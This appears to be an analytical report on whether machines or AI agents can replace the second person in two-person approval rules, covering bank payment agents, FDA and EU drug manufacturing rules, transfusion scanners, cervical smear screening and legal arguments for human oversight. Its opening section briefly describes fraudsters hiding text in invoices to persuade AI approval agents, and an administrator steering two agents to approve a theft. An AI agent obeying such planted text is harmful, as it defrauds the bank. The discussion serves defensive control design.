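A bank might use one AI agent to enter supplier payments and another to approve them. Each has its own login, so the self-approval block treats them as two users and lets the payments through. But the same administrator set up both agents and can change their instructions. If she adds her brother's company to the list of trusted suppliers and tells both agents to pay its invoices, the log will show one user entering each payment and another approving it, even though she arranged both steps.

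If one employee in 1,000 would steal given the chance, both members of a random pair would be dishonest in about one case in a million. The real risk is higher because thieves recruit accomplices. Replacing the pair with two agents under one administrator raises the risk back to one in 1,000, however rarely the agents make mistakes, because only the administrator has to be dishonest.

A practical test of separation is to list everyone who could approve a payment in each reviewer's name. Anyone on both lists can defeat the separation alone. For a human reviewer, the list includes the reviewer, anyone who knows the password and the IT staff who can reset it. For an AI agent, it includes anyone who can edit its instructions, replace its model or use its credentials. A human and an agent fail the test if the employee who enters payments can also adjust the agent that approves them.

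Outsiders can also get past both checks. A fraudster might hide text in an invoice that persuades an agent to approve it, and if both agents run on the same model, the same text may work twice. Adding a human approver does not fully solve the problem. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, fraud specialist Stephen T warns that criminals could send people large numbers of harmless requests until they approve everything by reflex.

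In February 2016, hackers used Bangladesh Bank's credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 transfer requests totaling about $951 million. The requests looked genuine because they came through the proper system with valid authentication. Five requests, worth $101 million, went through, and the thieves got away with $81 million.

Checks that the hackers did not control limited the loss. Many of the requests contained the word "Jupiter", part of a bank branch's address. Simple software flagged the word because it happened to match a name on a sanctions list, which led the New York bank to look more closely. Another bank stopped a $20 million transfer after noticing that the word "foundation" in the recipient's name was misspelt. Both checks worked because someone outside Bangladesh Bank ran them.

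Stephen T proposes several controls for agents that handle money. Each agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, and credentials that expire and cover only its own task. Spending limits and lists of permitted recipients should sit in a separate system that the agent cannot change. The bank should also protect those limits from undetected changes.

These are good proposals, but separate identities would only show which agent approved the payment. One dishonest administrator could still control both agents. To prevent this, the bank would also need different administrators for the two agents, and a rule that nobody can change an agent's instructions or limits without a second person's approval. GAO's advice on dividing up the design and testing of systems follows the same reasoning.

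A bank that did all this could reasonably argue that its second agent is a real safeguard against fraud. That might satisfy a general duty to keep good controls, but the agent would not count as an employee under MaRisk or a registered principal under FINRA's rule. The bank would still need two people to approve changes to the agents, instead of individual payments. Those changes are much rarer than payments, but a single corrupt one could affect every payment that follows.

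## Rules that accept a machine in place of one person: drug manufacturing, transfusion and cervical smears

Banks have to infer whether software may be the second approver of a payment, but US drug manufacturers have a written rule. It allows a machine to perform certain steps that once needed two people, provided that one person checks the result. US hospitals have done the reverse for blood transfusions, with a nurse doing the work and a scanner replacing the colleague who would have checked it.

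### A computer in the place of a "person"

The FDA's 1978 drug manufacturing rules required one employee to add an ingredient to a mixer and another to verify the addition. A second person also had to check weighed ingredients, the calculation of a batch's yield, and the cleaning of major equipment.

Some commenters on the draft feared that constant checking would lower employees' morale. The FDA replied in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding* (1978) that the checks covered work that involved "human judgment" and was therefore open to human error. An undetected error could put a wrongly formulated drug on the market.

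The same commenters suggested that a checker using a different instrument would sometimes catch more errors than two people using the same one. Two careful employees who read the same faulty scale will record the same wrong weight. The FDA encouraged separate instruments but thought requiring them would be too costly.

Manufacturers also asked whom they should name when a computer had done a step for which batch records must identify a person. The FDA answered in 1982, in the guide it reissued in 1987, that they could meet the requirement without naming anyone if they did three things:

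- document that the program contains adequate checks, and how well the program itself performs;
- validate the program, which means testing in advance that it does its job;
- record specific checks of the first step, the last step, and any point where the process branches.

A manufacturer that relied on a computer to check a step also had to show that the computer examined "the same conditions that a human being would look for", and did so at least as accurately.

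The requirement to examine the same conditions matters as much as the requirement of equal accuracy. An employee who verifies an ingredient reads the label and may also notice that the powder is the wrong colour or that the sack is torn. A scale measures weight better than the employee can, but it detects neither problem. Equal accuracy is also hard to show, because the manufacturer has to know how often its employees make mistakes, and few workplaces measure that.

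### A machine may perform a step but not check one

In September 2008 the FDA amended its drug manufacturing rules, having withdrawn an earlier version of the amendment that April because of objections. For certain listed steps, the rules require one person to do the work and another to check it. The new paragraph, § 211.68(c), lets automated equipment satisfy that requirement if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* still contained this wording in August 2026.

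The FDA changed the individual rules to match. If equipment calculates a batch's yield, for example, one person must independently verify the result.

| Who performs the step | Who checks it | Enough for the listed steps? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A second person | Yes |
| Automated equipment | One person | Yes |
| A person | Automated equipment | No |
| Automated equipment | Automated equipment | No |

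A drug factory may install a machine as an extra checker, but the machine does not count as one of the two people required. The factory can therefore reduce the step from two employees to one by buying a hopper that adds ingredients automatically, but not by buying a scanner to check an employee who adds them by hand.

Several commenters asked for more, and the FDA replied to each in the Federal Register's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008). One wanted a system's bar-code scan of ingredients and equipment to count as the second check when an employee adds an ingredient by hand. The FDA conceded that it "might be possible" to design a system that verified human work, but replied that people still had to verify steps performed by automated systems. The commenter had asked about a step performed by a person, so this reply did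 not answer the question. The FDA also refused, for similar reasons, to let machines check ingredients that employees had weighed.

The FDA could have given the better reason that a scan shows which sack the employee held up to the reader, but not which powder went into the mixer. A colleague who watches can see someone scan one sack and empty another. But this objection applies only to a design that relies on the scan alone. A scale under each scanned sack could confirm that the powder came from it.

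Other commenters wanted to let automated equipment both perform a step and check it, at least where the equipment had real-time alarms and needed no human intervention. The FDA called this a significant change from the existing rules. Its main argument came from a 1995 rulemaking, in which it had warned that computer malfunctions could cause serious production errors and that "no automated system exists that can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision". This is a good reason to have a person check a machine's work, but a weaker reason to forbid using a machine to check a person's work, because the employee doing the work would be there to notice if a scanner stopped working.

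One commenter pointed out that the FDA's guide from the 1980s seemed more permissive, since it covered steps "performed, supervised or checked" by a computer. The FDA answered that the guide only explained how to identify "persons" in batch records, and that its conditions still required people to do some tasks, such as recording the checks. That reading is possible but strained. But the guide includes a note on how to assess "how well a computer system checks a process step", which would have little purpose if a computer could never be the checker. A manufacturer should still follow the 2008 reply, which is more recent and explains the binding rule.

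Someone else argued that testing a system thoroughly before use was itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person standing beside it. The second person would then only need to confirm that the equipment's validation was up to date. The FDA rejected this argument too, and with better reason. A valve that opened correctly during validation can still stick when the factory makes the batch.

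### What the remaining person has to do

The FDA's proposal would have required a person to verify that the equipment had performed operations "accurately". Some commenters took this to mean that employees would have to repeat the machine's calculations by hand. The FDA chose the final wording, "properly performed the operation", to avoid that reading.

How often the person must check depends on the equipment. One commenter described biotech processes that add and remove components automatically over long periods, and saw no value in manual verification. The FDA replied that nobody had to witness each change in person, but that the manufacturer needed a suitable system of human oversight. The equipment's operator may do the checking if they have the training and experience for the task.

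These concessions make the human check easier, but they could also make it nearly useless. Another commenter observed that when a closed production line adds a liquid automatically, the operator cannot see whether the right amount went in and has to rely on information from the same equipment. If the equipment's sensor is wrong, the operator's check will be wrong too, so the correlation between their errors, discussed earlier for two reviewers, is close to 1.

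The FDA dealt with this problem best in its reply about automatic cleaning. A commenter proposed that the employee need only confirm that the system had reported a successful cycle without alarms. The FDA agreed that such reports would normally be a key factor, but said they would not always be the only one. It suggested that manufacturers might test whether the alarm works, monitor how much cleaning product each cycle uses, or check the rinse independently. All three give the employee evidence other than the machine's report, but the FDA offered them only as examples, so the rule does not guarantee that the person checking a machine will have such evidence.

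### Why laboratory records stayed outside

In drug laboratories, § 211.194 requires the person who performs a test to initial or sign the record, and a second person to review the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. Commenters asked the FDA to add this rule to the list in § 211.68(c), so that one person would be enough when automated equipment ran the test.

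The FDA declined because a person typically starts an automated test and makes sure the right equipment is used and works properly. In its view, that person still helps perform the test or oversees it, so the machine has not replaced the first person, and the reviewer is still the second.

This is hard to reconcile with another reply in the same document. A commenter asked whether an operator who selects the programme on an automatic cleaning machine has to sign for the cleaning. The FDA replied that starting the cycle does not count as performing the cleaning, so only the person who verifies the finished cleaning needs to sign. Like that operator, an analyst who starts a test may do little more than press a button.

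The distinction is easier to defend if it depends on what the two people do besides starting the machine. An analyst often prepares the sample and chooses settings that affect the result, and a careless choice can make a bad batch look good. A second person who reviews the record can catch that. But some laboratory systems now prepare their own samples, and the FDA's explanation no longer describes what typically happens with them. The rule has no exception for these systems, so the second signature is still compulsory.

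### An AI that wrote a factory's procedures

The FDA applied similar reasoning to AI in a letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. Inspectors visited in October 2025 and found insects and filth in the factory. They also found that the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The owner told them the firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When the inspectors pointed out that the firm had not validated its manufacturing process, the owner replied that the AI agent had never told the firm this was required.

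The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents the firm drafted with AI, but it did not object to the use of AI to draft them. If the firm resumes production, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent that it uses to draft documents.

Here, too, the machine may do the work and a person must check it. A warning letter to one company does not create a general rule, but the FDA based this demand on duties that every drug manufacturer has. The person checking also has to know enough to notice what a document leaves out. The owner did not know that validation was compulsory, so reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have revealed that it was missing.

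### Europe lets software check what people type

European inspectors have long accepted software as a checker, although for a narrower task. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) that covers computer systems. The annex recommends an additional accuracy check when an employee types in critical data, either "by a second operator or by validated electronic means". An archived earlier version from PIC/S, the international scheme through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards, gives an ingredient's weight and batch number as examples of critical data.

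When an employee in a US factory weighs an ingredient by hand, a second person must check the weight. A European factory could let validated software check the figure that the employee typed. The two rules differ in scope, because Annex 11 covers data entry and the US rule also covers the weighing. Software that receives the weight directly from the scale can detect a typing error, but it will not detect that the employee filled the container from the wrong sack.

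Under Annex 11, replacing a manual operation with a computer system should also not increase the overall risk of the process. Only a Qualified Person, the professional who certifies each batch before sale in the EU, may use a computer system to release one. Software may therefore check a number in the batch record, but a human must sign for the batch.

In July 2025 European regulators and PIC/S proposed to revise these guidelines. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, no longer mentions a second operator for typed data. Under the draft, systems should instead, where applicable, check that an entry is plausible, for example within an expected range, and alert the user if it is not.

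This would be a weaker check for some mistakes. If the permitted range is 10 to 15 kg and an employee types 14.2 instead of 12.4, the software will accept the entry. A colleague who compared the screen with the scale would see the error. The draft partly makes up for this by recommending that systems transfer data directly between instruments, so that people type less.

The draft still calls for a second person at a later stage. Someone not directly involved in the work should review the audit trail (the automatic record of who changed which data, when and why), normally before the batch is released. The reviewer looks for suspicious changes and need not read every entry, so the second person would mainly guard against manipulation, while software would check for typing errors. To protect the audit trail, the draft bars employees who do manufacturing work from having administrator rights.

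### A draft rule for AI in drug factories

Regulators published a separate draft on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, at the same time. It covers AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must not keep learning while in use and must always give the same output for the same input. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses.

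A model that meets these conditions may replace a manual process if it performs at least as well. The FDA set nearly the same standard for computer checkers in 1982, but the European draft gives more detail on what it requires. The manufacturer should know how well the existing process performs, set the pass mark before testing the model, and test it on data it wasn't trained on. The draft also has its own two-person rule to keep the test data separate. If a small company has to let someone who has seen the test data help train the model, that person should be paired with a colleague who hasn't seen it.

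The draft also allows manufacturers to test a model less if it only informs a person's decision. They should then monitor that person's training and consistency, as they would for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. This arrangement relies on human review to make up for reduced testing, and the face-matching experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that it can.

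In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared several months of results, it found that the tool had always rated problems from one site medium or low, though some should have been high. The company had trained the tool at a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave low scores when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing.

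A second employee who reviewed the same classifications one at a time would probably have approved them too. The error became visible only when someone compared many results, so periodically reviewing many results together was more useful here than adding another signature to each case.

Annex 22 is not yet in force. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected to finish the annex by the end of the year, but the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

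The ban on generative AI may be lifted. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing it, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about possible safeguards. According to the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), experts were asked what human oversight a system with such safeguards would still need, and whether it should be barred from some critical decisions regardless. The agency has not yet announced its answer.

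The 2011 wording remains in place until the new texts apply. An AI model could in principle be the "validated electronic means" that checks a typed weight, since the phrase does not exclude any kind of software, though this is an inference. A large language model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question would be difficult to validate.

### One nurse and a scanner

Blood of the wrong type can kill a patient within hours, so hospitals check that the blood matches the patient before a transfusion. In the United States, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most hospitals, sets the best-known standard for this check. Its goals for hospitals are not statutes, but losing accreditation can threaten a hospital's income and reputation.

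According to PSQH's *Technology and Safety*, an earlier version of the goal required two qualified caregivers to take part in identifying the patient, with one exception. The Joint Commission (2015) let hospitals use either two people or one person together with automated identification technology, such as bar coding. In either case, staff had to match the blood to the doctor's order and the patient to the blood.

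The nurse scans the bar codes on the patient's wristband and the blood bag. According to the Joint Commission's *Blood Transfusion Errors*, the nurse cannot proceed if the two do not match. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory mentions radio-frequency tags as an alternative to bar codes.

Here a person does the work and a scanner replaces the second person who would have checked it, an arrangement the FDA refused to allow in drug factories. The risk to the patient is no smaller than in drug manufacturing, so the rules must differ because of the task or the regulators' attitudes.

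The task suits a machine unusually well. It needs no judgement, because two long numbers either match or differ. A colleague's answer primed most of the second nurses in the Sydney hospital, but it can't prime a scanner. A scanner is also available at night, when a second nurse may be busy with another patient.

Scanning can only compare labels, which is its weakness. PSQH recounts the death of a woman in a hospital in Falls Church, Virginia, who had swapped beds with her roommate. A technician took a blood sample from the roommate by mistake, and the woman later received the wrong type of blood during surgery. A scan just before the transfusion would probably not have saved her, because her wristband and the bag would both have carried her name. The mistake was in the blood type on her record.

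Two nurses would also have missed the error, since they would have compared the same labels. To catch it, someone would have had to scan the wristband when taking the sample or compare the result with an earlier test. The Joint Commission's 2015 goals addressed mistakes at the sampling stage by requiring staff to label sample containers in the patient's presence.

Staff can also bypass a scanner's check. Koppel and colleagues reported in 2008 that nurses using bar codes for medicines had devised 15 kinds of workaround, including scanning copies of patients' bar codes kept away from the bedside. The scan then shows only that the bag matches the copy, so a hospital that replaces the second nurse with a scanner has to make sure that staff scan the wristband on the patient's arm.

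It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 standards still let hospitals choose between two people and one person with a scanner. Since 2015, the accreditor has introduced broader National Performance Goals. The goal on "correct care, correct time" requires hospitals to reliably identify the patient and match the treatment to that person (Joint Commission, 2025), which either method could achieve. But the 2015 wording shows only what the accreditor accepted then, so a hospital should check the current manual before relying on a scanner.

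### Machines that reread cervical smears

In a cervical smear test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a trained technician called a cytotechnologist looks for abnormal ones through a microscope. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some US laboratories missed cancers because their technicians, who were paid by the slide, read too fast. Congress passed a stricter laboratory law the next year.

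Under the federal rule that followed, now 42 CFR 493.1274, a pathologist must confirm every slide that a cytotechnologist finds abnormal. A second qualified person must review at least 10% of negative slides before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must choose these cases at random and include some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. Most women with a negative result therefore have only one reader, whereas breast screening in Britain uses two for everyone.

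Rechecking a random 10% of cleared slides catches few errors. If a laboratory's readers wrongly clear 100 abnormal slides in a year, about ten of them will be in the sample. A second reader who recognises 80% of abnormal slides will find eight of those ten, and the other 92 women will receive a false all-clear.

In 1995 the FDA approved two devices intended to find more of the missed slides among those a person had already judged negative. PAPNET used a neural network to select 128 images from each slide, which a cytotechnologist then viewed on a screen. AutoPap 300 QC scored each slide, and people reread those with the highest scores. If a device like AutoPap placed 60 of the 100 missed slides in the top 10%, the same reader would find 48 of them instead of eight, without reading any more slides. In practice the number would be lower, because a slide that fooled one reader is likely to be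 hard for another.

A laboratory cannot satisfy the 10% rule by having one of these devices do the review, because the rule requires a pathologist, a qualified supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to do it.

Whether the device may choose which slides people review is less clear. Read literally, the rule does not allow it, because the slides with the highest scores are not a random selection. The federal agency that enforces the rule might have accepted the device's choice as a better way to find errors, but whether it ever formally did so is unconfirmed. A separate paragraph of the rule requires laboratories that use automated screening devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions and meet the other requirements, so FDA approval alone does not waive the 10% review.

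Random selection makes sense because the laboratory must compare each reader's results with those of the laboratory as a whole, and a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often a reader misses something. A sample chosen by a machine would bias that estimate by leaving out errors that the machine also overlooks. A cautious laboratory could review a random 10% to measure its readers and also use the machine to find more of their mistakes.

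In 1998 the FDA approved a version of AutoPap that reads slides before any person does. It can classify up to 25% of them as needing no further review, and the laboratory reports these as negative without anyone looking at them. The device also selects at least 15% of slides for a second human reading. For the slides it clears, AutoPap replaces the only human reader. This goes further than any of the breast screening arrangements described earlier, in which at least one person looks at every mammogram.

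The 10% rule may not apply to slides that no person reads, because it covers cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative. If it doesn't, a woman whose slide was screened only by the machine has no chance of a human review under the rule.

The FDA thus allowed a machine to work alone on slides but required a person to check every automated step in a drug factory. It approved that particular machine for one task after examining the manufacturer's clinical data. The drug rule lets a factory use any suitable equipment, which the FDA has usually not examined, so it makes sense to keep a person involved.

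Later evidence was less favourable to the machines. MAVARIC, a British randomised trial published in 2011, found that readers with automated assistance were 8% less likely to detect the more serious precancerous changes than readers working manually. Approval in one country is therefore weak evidence of how a person and machine will perform together in another. The trial does not show that slides cleared by a machine alone were unsafe, because its devices mostly guided human readers to parts of a slide.

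Assisted reading also complicated the federal rule that limits a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day. Some newer devices show the reader only a few areas of each slide. In 2010, US regulators told laboratories to count such a partial reading as half a slide, and a partial reading followed by a full one as one and a half. Without this rule, a laboratory could use the device's speed to give each slide less human attention than the regulators had assumed.

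Smears are now less central to screening, because many programmes test for the virus that causes most cervical cancers and read smears only from women who have it. But the technology for reading them is still developing. In early 2024 the FDA cleared a digital system from Hologic in which AI selects images of cells, and a person reviews them and makes the diagnosis.

### Conditions these rules share

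The rules disagree about which person a machine may replace, and they leave different safeguards in place when it fails.

| Rule | Whose place the machine may take | What the user or maker must show first | If the machine fails or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing | The person who performs a listed step | That the equipment works satisfactorily | The person who checks the step has to notice |
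| EU Annex 11, 2011 version | The second operator who checks typed data | Validation, with no increase in overall risk | Critical processes need a tested backup arrangement |
| US transfusion goal, 2015 version | The second person at the bedside | No accuracy figure in the goal | The nurse may not proceed |
| AutoPap, 1998 version | The only reader of up to 25% of slides | Clinical data, reviewed by the FDA | A person reads slides that the device cannot process |

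Each rule limits the machine to a task defined in advance. The machine adds an ingredient, compares two numbers or scores a slide, and does not decide what else might be worth checking. Even AutoPap has to refer slides to a person when it cannot confidently clear them. An AI agent that approves payments has a much less definite task, so it is harder to show in advance that the agent is good enough.

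Most of the rules also compare the machine with the people it replaces instead of requiring it to make no mistakes. This is sensible, because a second person makes mistakes too. But a manufacturer that has never measured its employees' error rates can meet the standard on paper by assuming that they make many mistakes.

Someone is responsible in every case, though not always for the individual result. A named employee signs for the automated step in drug manufacturing, and the nurse who starts a transfusion is responsible for it. When only AutoPap has examined a slide, the laboratory and its supervising pathologist are responsible, but no one can be asked what they saw on the slide.

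Permission to use a machine also depends on keeping it in the condition in which it passed its tests. US drug manufacturers must check their equipment routinely under a written programme, and the draft Annex 22 would require them to consider retesting an AI model after any change to it or the process around it. In Bhandari's example, the company started using an unchanged model at another site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the model at a site where it was not trained.

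None of the rules requires anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors the remaining person catches. The FDA's 1982 guide and the draft Annex 22 both call for assessing the machine separately from the person who will work with it. A factory could meet either standard with a machine that is right 99.9% of the time and an employee who approves whatever it reports, even though that employee would catch none of the machine's errors.

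## Why regulators insist on people, and how well the reasons hold

Regulators who require a person to check a result usually don't explain what the person adds. Recital 73 of the AI Act justifies two reviewers by the harm that a wrong match can cause. That is a good reason to check carefully, but it doesn't explain why software couldn't do the checking. Legal scholars and data protection authorities have given fuller reasons. Most of these reasons support involving one person. Only one clearly supports requiring two people, and it concerns who controls the software.

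### Someone to hold responsible

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain that the law makes people liable in order to compensate victims and deter harmful conduct. Since no court can hold an AI system liable, a human overseer gives the court someone to hold liable.

Compensation is the weaker half of this argument, because a guard or a nurse can rarely afford to compensate anyone and the employer usually pays. Deterrence is more persuasive, because someone who could lose a job or a professional licence over a careless approval has a reason to look closely.

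However, the person who signs often has little control over what goes wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes what happened after Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Detroit. The three companies behind the facial recognition system all blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had put a poorly tested system into use.

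Somebody must still be responsible, even if this objection affects who it should be. A rule could name a manager who chooses the software, decides how much time reviewers get and can switch the system off, and one such person is enough. A second reviewer may weaken deterrence, since each reviewer can claim to have relied on the other.

### Someone who can refuse

A reviewer who must approve every decision cannot prevent a bad one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and AI oversight, reads Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. It cites the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

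A reviewer's formal power to override a decision may mean little in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

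Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers feel free to refuse. EDPS also cites an audit that found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the recommendations were right about 95% of the time, careful officers would have agreed with them about that often.

Software can also block a decision. A program that stops transfers above a limit does so regardless of pressure from an impatient manager, so it may be a firmer second reviewer than a junior employee. But the employer decides what the program blocks and can change that quickly, while the law can protect an employee from punishment for refusing. On this reasoning, at least one reviewer must be a human with protected authority, but the other check could be automatic.

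A second human would add most if they worked for someone else, because two colleagues may both approve whatever suits their employer. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. The professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not.

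### A human judgement for the person affected

Corrêa and colleagues also argue that people bring empathy to decisions. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps getting poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange extra help. A system that applied fixed standards would only record the poor marks.

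This is a good argument about grading, but most two-person rules concern questions of fact. Compassion can't change whether two blood labels match or whether two photographs show the same face. Discretion can also make decisions worse. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

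Human judgement matters more in deciding what to do about the facts than in establishing them. A guard who knows that a shopper is on the watchlist can still listen to her explanation before telling her to leave. That takes only one person, who need not have compared the photographs.

Having a human present may not be enough to satisfy the law either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, where the test is whether a human took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, where the test is whether humans oversee the system effectively. Humans can oversee a system effectively without taking part in every decision, and the paper argues that this may protect people better than having a human approve each case mechanically.

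In the 2023 ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the score had decisively shaped the lender's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's duties on human oversight. By the same reasoning, two guards who confirmed every alert could formally satisfy Article 14(5), and the shopper could still be subject to an automated decision if a ban from the shop affected her seriously enough.

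### Errors that differ from the machine's

A person can notice things the software wasn't built to detect. An officer who met Porcha Woodruff could see that she was pregnant, for example, but the system in Detroit only compared faces.

This reason supports having two checks that fail on different cases, but it doesn't require either check to be human. The reason also doesn't hold when the human just trusts the machine. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they were.

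Having two people decide separately is a better remedy than choosing a particular kind of reviewer. The EDPS recommends that a second person review the first one's decision where there is time to deliberate, and that two people decide without knowing each other's answers in fast-paced work such as air traffic control. But speed is a poor basis for choosing between these methods. Where the main danger is that both people will make the same mistake, separate decisions are better even when there is time to deliberate.

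### Software that one insider can change

In the example of the two payment agents, one administrator can make both programs approve a theft. If the approvers were people, an employee would have to deceive or recruit two colleagues.

Managers can influence large numbers of people too. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

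Still, a manager who gives improper orders creates witnesses, any of whom may object or later testify. Someone who edits a program's settings may leave only a log entry, which they might be able to delete. This is therefore a reason to require two people to approve changes to the software and its logs, but not each payment.

### Designing for untrustworthy overseers

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that lawmakers design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Voters can reasonably trust a government partly because elections, courts and fixed terms limit the damage a bad one can do. The EDPS lists Laux's six principles for AI oversight: written justification, limited terms, collective decisions, narrow powers, accountability in court, and transparency.

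Writing about drafts of the Act, Laux noted that lawmakers had given no reason why two overseers should be better than one for biometric identification under Article 14(5). One possible purpose was to guard against bad motives, much as a jury of twelve guards against one corrupt juror. Laux argued that lawmakers should add a third person if they wanted more competent decisions, because two people are almost always too few for a group to judge better than its individual members.

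The final recital refers to incorrect matches, so lawmakers chose the purpose that Laux thought required more than two people. Article 14(5) gives each reviewer a veto, whereas Laux's objection makes sense for majority votes, which two people cannot usefully hold. In the earlier example, adding a second reviewer with a veto stopped most of the false matches that one reviewer would have accepted, but adding a third to settle disagreements let more of them through again. A third person would mainly help the shop recognise people who really are on its watchlist.

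The rule is weaker against bad motives, even though Laux thought guarding against them was its most plausible purpose. Both reviewers can come from the same shop, with the same employer and perhaps a manager who wants fewer thefts. A lawmaker who seriously distrusted reviewers would require at least one from outside. Laux also suggests rotating auditors so that they don't grow too close to the companies they audit, but admits that rotation can leave them with less experience. A deployer could keep experienced reviewers and change who is paired with whom.

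### Whether oversight works, and how to prove it

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, others require human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. Worse, in Green's view, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without correcting them.

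One of Green's examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning. The score is useful only if it can change sentences, but then it needs to be accurate, and the judge's discretion cannot ensure that.

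Two-person rules could have the same effect, since two signatures look more reassuring than one. The check by two staff helped Foodstuffs pass the New Zealand regulator's inquiry. But the staff did not approve every alert, and left about three in ten unconfirmed. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a reviewer who compares two faces or two labels can see the evidence.

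Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone. That would suit a bar-code check well. Green would ban police facial recognition altogether, because greater accuracy would not remove the threat to civil liberties.

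Evidence is also a problem for enforcement. Suppose an authority suspects that two guards confirm whatever the software flags. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision proves little, because it usually takes many decisions to establish a bias. Re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the training materials and the time stamps in the log. A hundred confirmations in a row, each made within two seconds, would be hard to explain if the guards were really checking.

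An authority must also know what the right answer was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still judge the process fair. Most two-person rules avoid this difficulty because they deal with questions of fact, such as whether a face belongs to the person on the watchlist, or what a mammogram showed, which a later biopsy can often settle.

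Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the AI Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, while the deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and working conditions. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would keep the standards up to date, but a shop owner would still need someone to turn the research into a test with a pass mark.

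Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what such a test should measure. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding goal is for a person to take over when the system fails, a more demanding one is for the person to detect its errors, and the most demanding is for the person and the AI together to outperform either alone. A reviewer under a two-person rule has to detect errors, because taking over after a breakdown would not help a shopper whom the system had misidentified with high confidence.

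The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that EU institutions have more than one user independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also recommends a procedure for breaking ties and a record of how often the overseers disagree. It suggests testing staff without the system's help, planting anomalies where they can't affect anyone, and letting staff halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, so an institution that ticks few boxes has not necessarily broken any law.

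Disagreement rates are easy to collect and help show whether two reviewers are working independently. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 32% of them. If they never disagree, either both are excellent or they are copying each other, and planted cases with known answers can show which.

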